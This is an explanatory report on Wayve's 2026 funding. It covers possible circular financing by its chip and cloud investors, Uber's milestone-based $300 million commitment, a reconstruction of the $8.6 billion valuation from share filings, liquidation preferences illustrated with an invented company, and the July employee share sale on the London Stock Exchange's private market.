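The Next Web overstated Wayve's reach when it wrote that the company now had investment ties to the four companies behind "essentially every compute platform an automaker might deploy". Mobileye, Renesas and China's Horizon Robotics also sell driving chips to carmakers, and Tesla designs its own. The investments also don't prove that Wayve's software already runs equally well on each investor's hardware. Kendall described the new partners as "actively working with us on integration", which suggests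 the work is unfinished.

### Whether the money is circular

When a supplier invests in a customer, some of the money can come back to it as sales, which critics call circular financing. They mostly criticize much larger deals between chipmakers, cloud companies and AI laboratories, but the same concern could apply to Wayve's investors.

For example, a company that makes electric motors might buy 600,000 Fernhill shares at $5 each, for $3 million, in return for Fernhill ordering $2 million of its motors. The motors cost $1 million to make, so the motor company earns $1 million of profit on the order. That reduces the net cost of its shares to $2 million, or about $3.33 each, so it could be willing to pay $5 for a share it thought was worth only $3.33. Anyone who took $5 as its estimate of a share's value would then overvalue Fernhill by half. The motor company could also report $2 million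 of new sales funded by its own investment.

This holds only if Fernhill placed the order because of the investment. If Fernhill would have bought the same motors anyway, the motor company would have earned the same profit without investing, so the shares cost it the full $5.

Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Wayve and supply its computing. Wayve trains its models on Nvidia computing infrastructure hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Business Quarter's *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (2026). Part of whatever the two companies invested can therefore return to Microsoft as cloud fees, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Money can also return to Nvidia through a newer contract, under which Wayve will rent Nvidia's Blackwell processors from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Agrees to Supply Cloud Computing for Wayve's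 AI Driver*.

Payments run in different directions for the other strategic investors.

| Investor | What Wayve buys from it | What it buys from Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Nothing known |
| Nvidia | Training chips, through cloud companies | Nothing known |
| Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Stellantis | Nothing known | Driving software for their cars |
| AMD, Arm, Qualcomm | Nothing known | Nothing known; carmakers buy the chips |

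In-car chips are mostly outside the loop, since the carmaker normally pays for them when it builds the car. But a carmaker that owns part of Wayve gains a little when Wayve looks successful, so its contract is slightly weaker evidence of demand than one from a carmaker with no shares. A carmaker might also accept a high share price in exchange for a cheap licence. That would raise the valuation but reduce later revenue, and outsiders would see only the valuation.

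Butcher is sceptical of Nvidia's motives in general, and argues that the start-ups in its latest British and French investments all suit its own strategy. One sells software for building data centres faster, which would help Nvidia sell more chips. He doesn't examine the Wayve investment, and an investment that suits the buyer's strategy isn't necessarily overpriced. Still, his argument is a reason not to treat Nvidia's participation as a neutral judgement on Wayve's value.

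Wayve described the round as "led by financial investors", which is a good answer to questions about the price because lead investors negotiate it. Eclipse and Balderton profit if Wayve's shares rise, and neither sells Wayve chips or computing. Two of the investors do have links to chip companies. SoftBank has an interest in Arm, and Balderton is one of the venture firms working with Nvidia on the £2 billion that Nvidia promised to British AI start-ups in September 2025. But neither link would obviously compensate a fund for overpaying on an investment this large.

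The carmakers also have a practical reason to invest, since a shareholder can hope for earlier access to new versions of the AI Driver and some say in which features come first. Fitting the software to a car means connecting it to the manufacturer's own computers, operating system and maps, and Mercedes-Benz had worked on this with Wayve for several years before it signed. Mercedes-Benz's continued work with Nvidia suggests that its stake didn't oblige it to use Wayve's software exclusively.

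Wayve's bank balance is further evidence against a large loop, at least up to February. When Kendall announced the Series D, he told Reuters that Wayve still had the "vast majority" of the $1.05 billion it raised in 2024. It can't have spent more than half of that round in 21 months, and the spending would have covered salaries, cars and offices as well as computing. Wayve therefore didn't need new money from Microsoft or Nvidia to pay its bills to them. This argument will weaken if Wayve's computing costs rise sharply, as the CoreWeave contract suggests they might.

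On this evidence, the circular part of the Series D is probably small, and the objection matters more for interpreting the list of famous names than for the price. Wayve hasn't published three facts that could change that judgement. The first is how much Microsoft and Nvidia each invested, compared with what Wayve pays for Azure and for Nvidia's chips. If they invested $50 million between them, they can hardly have affected the price of a $1.2 billion round, but if Nvidia invested $500 million, its motives matter a great deal. The second is whether any strategic investor's contract required Wayve to buy the investor's products or promised the investor cheaper software. The third is whether the strategic investors bought the same class of shares as Eclipse and Balderton, at the same price and with the same rights.

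## Uber's payments tied to milestones

Uber bought shares in the Series D and has promised Wayve up to $300 million more if the two companies' robotaxi plans reach agreed targets. Uber's law firm, Cooley (2026), writes that Uber "invested" in the Series D and "will also invest" the milestone money.

Neither company has published what Uber paid for its Series D shares, but Uber's accounts suggest an upper limit. Uber (2026) reported buying $332 million of shares in private companies in the first quarter of 2026, when the round closed. That total covers every private stake it bought that quarter, including any in other self-driving companies. If Uber had paid for its Wayve shares by the end of March, it supplied at most about 28% of the round, and probably much less.

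The notes on investments and commitments in the same report don't mention Wayve or the $300 million. The omission isn't surprising, because the sum is about 3% of the cash Uber's business generates in a year.

### How a conditional promise works

Suppose the supermarket chain splits the $3 million it promised Fernhill, the fictional robot company, into three payments of $1 million, due when 30, 60 and 100 robots are working in its depots.

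The supermarket pays nothing when the two sides sign the contract, which defines what counts as a working robot, who checks, and the deadline for Fernhill to qualify. Fernhill then builds and installs 30 robots with its own money and sends the supermarket proof. After checking the proof, the supermarket pays $1 million in return for new Fernhill shares. The same steps follow at 60 robots and at 100. If Fernhill stops at 70, it receives $2 million in total and may never receive the rest.

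Suppose the project costs Fernhill $200,000 a month and the first 30 robots arrive six months late. Fernhill has to find an extra $1.2 million before it receives its first $1 million. The supermarket waits longer for its robots but keeps its money in the meantime. The company doing the work therefore bears most of the cost of a delay, even if somebody else causes it.

The terms of Uber's milestone payments matter for Wayve because other organisations control much of its timetable. Regulators grant the permits, carmakers build the vehicles, and Uber puts them on the road. If a target counted cars in service, Uber could postpone its payment by ordering fewer cars. A contract can guard against that, for example by extending the deadline when the investor causes the delay, but Wayve hasn't disclosed whether its contract does.

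How the contract sets the share price can matter as much as the targets. If Fernhill's shares double from $5 to $10 by the time all 100 robots are working, a contract that fixed the price at $5 would let the supermarket buy $6 million of shares for $3 million. If the robots failed, it would pay nothing. Setting the price on the day of payment removes this advantage, and the supermarket gets 300,000 shares instead of 600,000. For Wayve, $300 million would buy about 3.3% of the company at the Series D price and about 1.7% at twice that price.

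Wayve can't spend Uber's $300 million until it meets the milestones, so the money shouldn't count as cash in hand. Wayve also can't rely on the money if robotaxis do badly, because Uber won't owe it then. There is little doubt that Uber can pay.

Wayve can wait for Uber's milestone payments because in February it still had most of its 2024 funding as well as the new $1.2 billion. It is therefore under less pressure to launch before its software is ready than a company short of cash would be.

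### The terms nobody has published

Wayve and Uber have not published the targets, the dates or the price of any later shares. Wayve wrote only that the capital would support "multi-year deployments" of robotaxis on Uber's network. The Next Web's *Wayve raises $1.5 Billion in Series D* calls the conditions "deployment targets", which could refer to cities, cars, trips or the removal of the safety driver. The London rides that began in September would meet a target for carrying the public, but not one for driverless service, because they have a driver behind the wheel.

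The form of Uber's payments is also uncertain. Cooley's use of the word "invest" suggests that Uber will receive shares, as does Uber's usual practice. But Uber sometimes lends money through convertible notes, which can turn into shares when agreed events occur. Its first-quarter report describes such arrangements without naming the borrowers. If Uber paid Wayve this way, Wayve would owe the money until the notes converted.

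### What Uber wants from its investments

Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in August that the company's investments in self-driving software companies are typically purchases of shares "with clear milestones". He said they give Uber "roadmap visibility", or knowledge of what a partner plans to build and when, and a place at the "front of the line" when the partner starts selling its technology. He was describing Uber's general approach and did not discuss Wayve's contract.

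Krishnamurthy also said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. Wayve's figures are compatible with that ratio. If Uber bought $100 million of Series D shares, it would have committed $400 million in total and the other February investors would have put in $1.1 billion, or $2.75 for every dollar from Uber. Krishnamurthy didn't specify whether the ratio counts money Uber has promised but not yet paid.

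He presented the $2.50 as a benefit of Uber's involvement, but that is harder to accept for Wayve. The three lead investors had all backed the company before Uber did, and they might well have invested again without Uber. Uber's promise probably helped, since it showed investors that a large customer wanted Wayve's robotaxis, but the ratio doesn't measure how much.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that it expected to commit over $10 billion to autonomous vehicles in the coming years. This includes shares in developers, infrastructure such as depots, and commitments to buy vehicles. Krishnamurthy said most of it was for deals Uber had already announced. The $300 million for Wayve is at most 3% of the total.

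Uber is spending this money because robotaxis threaten its main business. The Next Web reported in August that Uber's shares had fallen 12% in 2026, and attributed the fall to worry that self-driving fleets could bypass a company that relies on human drivers. Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020, and now wants to be the network that connects passengers with other companies' robotaxis.

Khosrowshahi argues that many developers will coexist, as several leading AI models do, each doing best in different places and vehicles. If he is right, small stakes in many developers are a sensible hedge, because most of them will want a shared source of passengers. If one or two developers pull far ahead, they could rely on their own apps, and Uber would need them more than they needed Uber. He has an obvious interest in the first outcome. He estimates that autonomous vehicles make less than 0.5%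 as many trips as Uber does, so the market is still too small to show which outcome is more likely.

Uber's partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network over the coming years. In November, ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reported that Uber had announced more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027. If the 2027 figure covers the whole network, more than 95% of the committed vehicles would still be to come at that point.

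### The Waabi deal

Uber made a very similar promise in January 2026 to Waabi, a Canadian company that started with self-driving trucks. Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* divides the $1 billion into a $750 million Series C and $250 million from Uber that depends on milestones. As with Wayve, the headline total includes money the company had not yet received.

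| | Waabi | Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding round | $750 million | $1.2 billion |
| Uber's milestone money | $250 million | Up to $300 million |
| Conditional part of the headline total | 25% | 20% |
| Robotaxis promised to Uber | At least 25,000 | No number published |
| Exclusive to Uber's network | Yes | No exclusivity announced |
| Buyer of the vehicles | None agreed at the time | Uber |
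| Payment targets | Not published | Not published |

Waabi made a larger public commitment than Wayve, agreeing to put at least 25,000 robotaxis exclusively on Uber's network. Axios reported that nobody had yet named the vehicle, the cities or the dates. Uber's promise works out at $10,000 for each of those 25,000 robotaxis. The same figure can't be calculated for Wayve because it has announced how many markets it plans to enter but not how many cars.

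Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, was chief scientist of the self-driving unit that Uber sold, and Uber has held a stake in Waabi since she founded it in 2021. These older ties might explain why Waabi accepted exclusivity. Wayve has less reason to accept it, because its business depends on selling the same software to as many customers as possible.

### Who owns the cars

Uber plans to own and run the fleet of Wayve-powered robotaxis in more than ten markets. Buying the cars could cost it far more than the $300 million it has promised Wayve. Khosrowshahi told analysts that the robotaxi Uber is ordering from the carmaker Lucid would cost about $70,000 to $80,000. At that price, $300 million buys roughly 4,000 cars. Wayve's partners may build cheaper vehicles, but a fleet spread across ten large cities would soon need thousands of them. Uber's spending on cars goes to the carmakers, but it means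 Wayve doesn't have to raise the money for the fleet itself.

The owner of a fleet loses money when cars sit idle. Uber says it already has the passengers to fill them, and Khosrowshahi said that daily trips per autonomous vehicle on its network are often in the mid-20s to low 30s. With Uber as the owner, Wayve avoids most of the cost of empty cars but gives up control of fares, the relationship with passengers and the decision to add more vehicles.

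Wayve's fee for each robotaxi is not public. One possible model is Uber's arrangement with Lucid and the software developer Nuro, in which Uber pays Nuro for every mile its software drives. If Wayve has similar terms, its income will depend on how much Uber uses the cars.

Uber also may not own all of the Wayve robotaxis itself. In its Lucid deal, either Uber or fleet operators it chooses can buy the vehicles, and the minimum order rose from 20,000 to 35,000 in April. Uber is also talking to outside investors about helping to finance fleets. If they help finance Wayve's robotaxis, the speed of expansion will depend partly on whether they find the returns attractive.

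### Uber's other partners and Wayve's bargaining position

Uber backs several companies that compete with Wayve. It has stakes in Waabi and in Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, and it works with more than 20 autonomous-vehicle companies. Baidu, the Chinese technology group, plans to offer rides through Uber in London, Wayve's home city. Nvidia, which supplies Wayve and owns part of it, expects to have its technology on Uber's network in 28 cities by 2028.

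When an analyst asked about Uber's relationship with Waymo, Khosrowshahi said that Uber did not want to depend on one partner and was developing others to create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning commercial terms attractive to Uber. The same applies to Wayve. If Wayve asks for a higher fee in its fifth city, Uber can offer that city to another company.

Uber could weaken Wayve further in two other ways. It is equipping hundreds of cars with sensors to record driving data, which it will supply to all its partners. Wayve presents the variety of its own data, from more than 70 countries, as an advantage over competitors, and shared data would reduce that advantage. Uber also sees the plans of partners that compete with each other. Even if it keeps each company's secrets, it will negotiate with Wayve knowing more about Wayve's rivals than Wayve does.

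Wayve has some bargaining power with Uber. It can earn money without Uber by selling driver-assistance software for ordinary cars, and it hasn't announced any agreement that would stop it from supplying another ride-hailing company. Uber also needs good alternatives to Waymo, which has its own app. Uber's shares in Wayve give it a reason to want the company to succeed, but a weak one, because it can also profit from several of Wayve's competitors.

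Uber still seems to have more bargaining power than Wayve in robotaxis. It chooses where the cars go and how many to buy, and it holds $300 million that Wayve has yet to earn. Wayve's best protection is its consumer-car business, because earning more there reduces its need to accept Uber's terms.

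## What the $8.6 billion valuation means

Wayve's post-money valuation of $8.6 billion includes the $1.2 billion that investors paid in February, so its pre-money valuation was $7.4 billion. The round's investors bought about 14% of the company ($1.2 billion divided by $8.6 billion). Several of them already owned shares, so together they hold more than 14%.

The valuation is one share price multiplied by a number of shares. Wayve announced neither, but its Companies House filings are detailed enough to reconstruct both.

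### The share price and the number of shares

CompTrack's *WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD*, a web page that copies data from the public register, lists 1,958,315 shares that Wayve issued on 9 February 2026 at £392.549 each, or about $530. The page also contains placeholder contact details and two incompatible sets of accounts, but its share data looks sound. The sums raised equal the number of shares multiplied by the price, and the April sale exactly matches the change in Wayve's total share capital.

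In April Wayve issued another 112,830 shares at the February price of £392.549 each, raising £44.29 million. That is about $60 million, which matches the amount AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures invested, so the chip companies almost certainly paid the February price, although Wayve didn't announce what they paid. The price of any shares Uber receives for its conditional $300 million is still undisclosed, so the last row below assumes that Uber pays the same price as everyone else.

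| Stage | Post-money valuation | Bought with Series D money | All other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| February round | $8.60 billion | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| After the April extension | $8.66 billion | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| If Uber pays its $300 million in full | $8.96 billion | 17.4% | 82.6% |

The last row may explain why BusinessCloud put the valuation at "almost $9bn" in April. If so, its figure included money that Uber had not yet paid.

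Each Wayve share has a nominal value, a formal face value unrelated to its price, of £0.0001. On 15 April the company's total share capital at face value was £1,402.8397, so it had issued 14,028,397 shares. At the Series D price, those shares were worth £5.51 billion, or about $7.4 billion, which matches the pre-money valuation only by coincidence. The data company Beauhurst also values Wayve at £5.51 billion, probably by the same multiplication.

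At $530 a share, the $8.66 billion valuation after the extension implies about 16.3 million shares, 2.3 million more than Wayve had issued. Those extra shares account for about $1.2 billion, or a seventh of the valuation. Most of them are probably staff options, which post-money valuations usually include even though the shares haven't been issued yet.

The listed shares sold at the Series D price in February and March raised £770 million, or about $1.04 billion, which is $160 million less than the announced $1.2 billion. Wayve also issued 257,115 shares on 9 February at face value, for £25.71 in total. At the full price those shares would be worth about $136 million, enough to close most of the gap if investors had paid for them under an earlier agreement. But companies also issue shares this cheaply to staff who exercise options. The missing money may also have arrived later, or CompTrack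 may have missed a filing.

### SoftBank's stake

CompTrack's list of shareholders shows a SoftBank company, SVF II Pacific, with 4,046,891 shares, or 35% of the total, and Kendall with 8.2%. The percentages imply about 11.6 million shares in all, so the list must date from before the Series D. At the Series D price, SoftBank's older shares are worth about $2.1 billion.

SoftBank already held roughly a third of Wayve, which affects how much weight its approval of the price deserves. It had more to gain from a high price than from a low one unless it bought at least the same fraction of the round, about $400 million. Eclipse and Balderton, the other two lead investors, may have had different incentives.

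SoftBank's holding also implies that Wayve's undisclosed 2024 valuation was at most roughly $3 billion. SoftBank first invested in Wayve in the Series C, which raised $1.05 billion. Even if it had supplied all of that money, it would have paid about $260 a share, half the Series D price. At $260, Wayve's 11.6 million issued shares would have been worth $3 billion. The share price therefore probably at least doubled in under two years. This estimate leaves out staff options, and it does not hold if SoftBank also bought shares from earlier investors.

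### Why one price doesn't fit every share

Multiplying one share price by the total number of shares treats all shares as equally valuable, which they usually aren't in companies backed by venture capital. New investors normally receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares held by founders and staff lack. The most important is the liquidation preference, the right to be paid first if the company closes or is sold.

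The BVCA's *New Articles of Association* (2023), a template from the trade body for British private equity and venture capital, shows how the right usually works in Britain. Preferred shareholders receive either a fixed sum for each share or what the share would fetch as an ordinary one, whichever is larger. Ordinary shareholders divide anything left. If there isn't enough money to pay the fixed sums, the preferred shareholders divide all of it.

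New investors in Fernhill, the invented robot company, paid $10 million for 2 million of its 10 million shares. Suppose their shares are preferred, and each carries a fixed sum equal to the $5 they paid for it.

| Sale price of Fernhill | New investors receive | Per share | Everyone else receives | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | $4.00 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 million | $10 million | $5.00 | $10 million | $1.25 |
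| $50 million | $10 million | $5.00 | $40 million | $5.00 |
| $100 million | $20 million | $10.00 | $80 million | $10.00 |

At $50 million or more, the preference makes no difference. Below that, the new investors do better than everyone else, and founders who own 60% of the company can end up with much less than 60% of the money.

The preference also makes the post-money valuation overstate what Fernhill is worth today. Suppose it has three equally likely futures: it fails and pays out nothing, a buyer pays $20 million, or a buyer pays $100 million. The new investors receive nothing, $10 million or $20 million, an average of $10 million, so $5 a share was a fair price if we ignore the return they would want for waiting. Everyone else receives nothing, $10 million or $80 million, an average of $30 million, or $3.75 a share. The whole company is worth $40 million on average, so its $50 million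 post-money valuation is 25% too high. This happens because the valuation applies the price of the new investors' better shares to the ordinary ones.

The BVCA template also protects preferred shareholders if the company later sells shares for less than they paid. Suppose Fernhill has a bad year and sells 2 million more shares at $2.50. The usual formula averages the old and new prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. Here, 10 million shares at $5 and 2 million at $2.50 average about $4.58. Fernhill then gives the earlier investors about 182,000 free shares on top of their 2 million, which lowers their average cost per share to that level. The founders and staff get no free shares, so their stakes shrink further.

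Both rights normally end when a company floats on the stock market. Under the template, preferred shares automatically become ordinary shares just before a flotation that meets agreed conditions. The liquidation preference is therefore worth most to investors when they fear a disappointing sale or a failure, and least when they expect a large flotation soon.

### How large the gap usually is

The main academic study of the problem is *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020). Gornall and Strebulaev took the terms of each class of shares in 135 American unicorns from legal filings and used a model to value each class separately. The reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above the model's fair value, and for 14 of the companies they were more than double it. They also found that most of the companies had given their recent investors major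 protections.

An average overstatement of 48% means that fair value was about two-thirds of the headline valuation. At that ratio, Wayve's fair value would be $5.8 billion rather than $8.6 billion. This only indicates how large the gap can be, because the study covers American companies, its fair values come from a model rather than from sales, and its results depend on contract terms that vary a great deal. If Wayve gave its Series D investors only a simple preference, its gap could be much smaller than the average.

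### Wayve's own share classes

Wayve has preferred shares. Baillie Gifford's *Valuation as at 30 November 2025* (2025) lists the Wayve holding of its Schiehallion Fund, a listed fund, as "Series B Pref." Companies House's *Filing history for WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD (10924127)* lists 19 changes to the name or designation of share classes between May and August 2025, and CompTrack shows three more in May and June 2026.

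These entries show that Wayve has more than one class of share but don't list each class's rights. Those rights are in the company's articles of association, which British companies must also file publicly. The clauses most useful for understanding the valuation would cover whether Series D investors rank ahead of earlier ones and whether they can claim more than they paid. Investors may have further rights under a private shareholders' agreement.

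Even on ordinary terms, a liquidation preference could greatly change how the proceeds of a sale are divided. Suppose that only the Series D shares carry a preference, equal to the $1.26 billion their buyers paid, and that somebody buys Wayve for half its valuation, $4.33 billion. The Series D investors get all their money back. The remaining $3.07 billion goes to the owners of the other shares, which were worth $7.4 billion at the headline valuation. They receive about 41% of the Series D price per share, instead of the 50% they would get without the preference. If the investors in every earlier round have the same preference, up to about $2.6 billion could rank ahead of the ordinary shares.

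Some evidence suggests that buyers don't see a wide gap. The employee share sale in July also valued Wayve at $8.6 billion, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *Wayve, PISCES and the question AIM should be asking*, and employees usually hold ordinary shares or options on them.

### How Baillie Gifford values its stake

Funds that own shares in private companies must regularly estimate what those shares are worth. These estimates, called marks, can show whether an investor still believes in the price set in a funding round after the round is over.

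Baillie Gifford's *Valuation as at 31 October 2025* (2025) lists the Schiehallion Fund's Wayve shares at $53.3 million. A month later, the fund valued them at $53.8 million, or 3.3% of its assets. The 0.85% increase probably came entirely from the exchange rate. The fund holds Wayve in pounds and reports in dollars, and its main private holdings in euros all rose by the same 0.55% that month.

The fund seems to have kept its estimate unchanged in November, although the Financial Times had reported in October that Wayve was discussing a valuation of about $8 billion. Either the fund had already raised its estimate or it was waiting for a deal. The valuation lists don't give the number of Wayve shares the fund holds, so these estimates can't be converted into a value for the whole company.

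Wayve was the fund's eighth-largest holding at the end of November, according to Baillie Gifford. In a July presentation to investors, Baillie Gifford (2026) still discussed Wayve as a holding and mentioned the upcoming taxi pilots with Uber, but did not give a price for the stake.

If the Schiehallion Fund values Wayve close to the Series D price, that would add little evidence. According to its annual report, the fund raised its valuation of SpaceX after reports of a share sale at a higher price, and a reported share auction supported its valuation of ByteDance (Schiehallion Fund, 2026). If it treats Wayve the same way, its valuation will mostly repeat the price that Wayve's investors agreed in February. A reduction would be more informative. The fund can lower a valuation without a new deal, as it did with the finance company Brex after similar companies lost value and Brex's growth slowed.

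### Comparison with other self-driving companies

The investment bank Rothschild & Co lists Wayve's and Waymo's funding rounds among February's most notable deals. Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $110 billion, but Rothschild doesn't specify whether that valuation includes the new money. Waymo's post-money valuation is about 13 times Wayve's if it does, or about 15 times if the new money brings the total to $126 billion.

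| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | $16 billion | $110 billion, possibly before the new money |
| Wayve | February 2026 | $1.2 billion | $8.6 billion post-money |
| Waabi | January 2026 | $750 million, plus $250 million from Uber if it meets milestones | Not in Axios' report |
| Oxa | Early 2026 | $50 million from Britain's National Wealth Fund | Not in Rothschild & Co's report |

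Wayve and Waymo sold similar stakes for very different sums. Wayve sold 14%, and Waymo sold between 12.7% and 14.5%, depending on how its $110 billion valuation is defined.

The 13- or 15-fold difference in valuation reflects the companies' different businesses, not just investors' views of their software. Waymo runs its own robotaxi service, so its valuation includes the fares it hopes to collect and the fleet and operations it needs. It already carries passengers without a driver, while Wayve's London service still has a driver behind the wheel. Wayve receives a licence fee, and Uber collects the fares and pays most of the cost of the cars. A licensing company could therefore have a much lower valuation than a fleet operator and still be the better investment if its fees were nearly all profit, but it could be worth very little if carmakers drove those fees down.

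Waabi is closer to Wayve in size. Axios reports that it uses one AI system for both trucks and robotaxis. A ten-year deal to carry freight for Uber also gives Waabi a way to earn revenue from its trucks, separately from robotaxis. Wayve has no trucking business but, unlike Waabi, has contracts for consumer cars. Even with a published valuation for Waabi, comparing the two companies would require comparing expected income from freight with expected income from driver assistance.

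Aurora, which also concentrates on trucks, and the Chinese robotaxi companies Pony.ai and WeRide raise a different problem because they are listed. Their market values change every trading day and are based on the price of ordinary shares. Wayve's valuation comes from a private sale in February, probably of preferred shares, and seems to count unissued options, which a simple market value leaves out. Comparing it with a listed company's market value would tend to make Wayve look relatively more valuable, even if investors thought equally well of both businesses.

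Two other private developers have business models more like Wayve's. Nuro licenses its driving software for robotaxis, so it is a reasonable comparison for Wayve's work with Uber. Momenta, a Chinese company, supplies driving software to carmakers, as Wayve is due to do for Nissan. But Nuro is a poor guide to what carmakers will pay for driver assistance, and Momenta's prices reflect intense competition between suppliers in the Chinese car market.

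## The employee share sale of July 2026

In July 2026, Wayve employees sold $85 million of their shares to investors through the London Stock Exchange's Private Securities Market. The sale raised no new capital for Wayve. At the Series D valuation, $85 million is about 1% of the company, or roughly 160,000 shares if the buyers paid February's price of about $530 each.

Only current employees could sell, and only part of their vested equity, meaning shares and options they had earned by staying at the company for an agreed time. The sale averages about $70,000 for each of Wayve's 1,200 staff, but Wayve hasn't published how many took part.

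### From announcement to completion

The tender offer opened on 30 June, according to *Wayve's tender and the 81% problem* (Smalera, 2026). The next day, Wayve told City AM that staff would sell to approved investors and that its existing investors were not selling, according to *Wayve hands London private market 'major boost' with $85m share sale* (Koopman, 2026). Kendall wrote on X that the sale reflected a commitment to "retain and reward the best talent in our industry".

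He added that Wayve had done this once before. Tech.eu places that first sale in the 2024 Series C round. The coverage doesn't give the sale's size or specify whether the $1.05 billion announced for the round included it. If it did, Wayve itself received less than that amount.

The auction took place on 8 July, and LSEG announced its completion the same day. Young wrote on 10 July that staff had begun selling "today", perhaps because the trades settled that day. Cavendish, a broker that worked on the sale, says in its guide *An Introduction to the Private Securities Market* (2026) that trades settle two days after an auction.

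Some coverage misidentified the sellers. Huxford (2026), in *Wayving, not floating*, wrote that early investors would also sell, and Morningstar's *Why Wayve’s Record Pisces Trade Could Mean Fewer IPOs, Not More* carries a correction that the sale was for employees only.

### How a PISCES auction works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, is testing the PISCES framework until June 2030, according to the FCA's *PS25/6* (2025). Several operators can run markets under the framework. The London Stock Exchange opened one, the Private Securities Market, in February 2026.

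A company needs its shareholders' approval to join the market. The London Stock Exchange's *Private Securities Market Rules* (2026) also normally require it to meet two of three tests: a fundraising of at least £10 million in the past three years that included experienced outside investors, total assets of at least £20 million, or annual turnover of at least £10 million. Wayve could qualify on its fundraising and assets without any revenue. Companies may also have to amend their articles of association, which might explain some of the changes Wayve made to its share classes in May and June.

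The company then chooses who may buy. Institutions, wealthy or sophisticated individuals, and the company's own employees can use the market, but the general public cannot. An open auction accepts all eligible investors. In a permissioned auction, the company sets further conditions and decides who meets them, but it can exclude a buyer only to promote or protect its legitimate commercial interests, for example to stop a competitor from seeing its accounts. Wayve held a permissioned auction, the market's first.

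The rules set minimum notice periods, which give these latest possible dates for an auction on 8 July:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June | The company applies for the auction and sends the exchange its proposed disclosures |
| 1 July | It publishes the final disclosures to permitted investors, who can ask questions |
| 2 July | Questions close |
| 7 July | The company answers the questions or declines to |
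| 8 July | The exchange runs the auction |
| 10 July | Buyers receive their shares and sellers their money |

The required disclosures include three years of accounts, the rights of each share class in an insolvency, the price of every share issue in the past three years, material contracts and the main risks. Wayve's July buyers may therefore have seen its liquidation preferences, its 2024 share price and perhaps the terms of Uber's conditional investment. But a company can leave out most items if publishing them would harm its interests or break a contract. It must always disclose its directors' share dealings, and it can withhold a major shareholder's details only if disclosing them would put that person at risk of violence or intimidation.

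Neither the exchange nor the FCA checks the quality of the disclosures. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the regime as "buyer-beware". Investors who lose money can sue the company. According to Ashurst, another law firm, they need to show that the company was negligent in preparing the required information, or reckless in preparing anything extra, such as forecasts.

The company can also set a minimum and maximum for both the share price and the number of shares sold. The exchange matches orders within those limits, and nobody has to publish the price afterwards.

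Investors and employees must place orders through firms called Registered Auction Agents, which also check that buyers are eligible. The investment bank Stifel was the sole placement agent, the firm that finds buyers. Crowdcube, best known for crowdfunding, managed the employees' side. According to Oaklins' *Landmark US$85 million employee secondary share transaction for Wayve* (2026), Cavendish was Crowdcube's trading agent, so it probably entered the employees' orders.

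The exchange's standard fee is small for a sale of this size. Hill Dickinson's *FCA paves the way for the LSE’s ‘Private Securities Market’* puts it at £25,000 a year for two auctions, with some introductory fees waived.

### Employee options and tax

Start-up employees often hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an engineer at Fernhill, the invented robot company, has options to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each. If Fernhill's shares sell for $5, she can pay $10,000 for shares worth $50,000 and make $40,000 before tax.

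Britain has two tax-favoured schemes for employee share options, Enterprise Management Incentives (EMI) and the Company Share Option Plan (CSOP). If an employee meets the conditions, the profit is generally taxed as a capital gain instead of as salary, usually at a lower rate. But many option contracts let staff buy their shares only when the company is sold or floated, and staff could lose the tax advantage if that condition is changed.

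In May 2025 the government said it would let companies amend existing EMI and CSOP options so that staff could exercise them in a PISCES sale and keep the tax treatment. Companies can include the same right in new options. EMI is meant for smaller companies, so at Wayve it would mainly help people who joined early. Wayve hasn't announced which schemes its staff use.

PISCES trades are also exempt from stamp duty, the 0.5% tax that buyers of British shares normally pay. On $85 million, that saves about $425,000.

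### Whether the price matched February's

The sale almost certainly took place at the February price. Koopman, Huxford and Edwin Coe all reported that it valued Wayve at $8.6 billion, the post-money figure that Wayve (2026) announced for the Series D. Smalera gave $8.5 billion but described it as the valuation reportedly set in February, so he seems to have had the February figure slightly wrong rather than to have reported a discount of about 1%. Wayve hasn't published the July share price, which would confirm the valuation.

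### What a controlled price can show

Suppose Fernhill's employees and a group of investors submit these orders in an auction:

| Price | Shares staff would sell | Shares investors would buy | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 40,000 | 140,000 | 40,000 |
| $5 | 70,000 | 120,000 | 70,000 |
| $6 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| $7 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

An auction normally sets the price at the level where the most shares trade, which is $6 here. If Fernhill set a maximum of $5, the price in its last funding round, 70,000 shares would trade at $5. Outsiders would see an unchanged price and wouldn't know that investors had been willing to pay more. A minimum price can hide weak demand in the same way, although fewer shares would then sell.

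The $8.6 billion figure appeared in the press a week before Wayve's auction, so the auction can't have set it. The completed sale shows that investors wanted at least $85 million of shares at that price. But Wayve chose the amount and used Stifel to find buyers, so a full sale was likely by the time the auction opened. Wayve hasn't published its price limits or said whether investors wanted more shares than were available.

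Smalera argues that a sale like this may just repeat the price of the last funding round, because the company controls the timing, the buyers and the terms. He edits a publication for Augment, whose affiliate is a broker for private shares, so his employer would benefit from more frequent trading. His description still fits Wayve's sale well. He also considers the opposing view that regular sales by a company build up a real, if thin, record of prices. Wayve's two sales in about 26 months, both during or soon after a funding round, are too few to provide much of a record.

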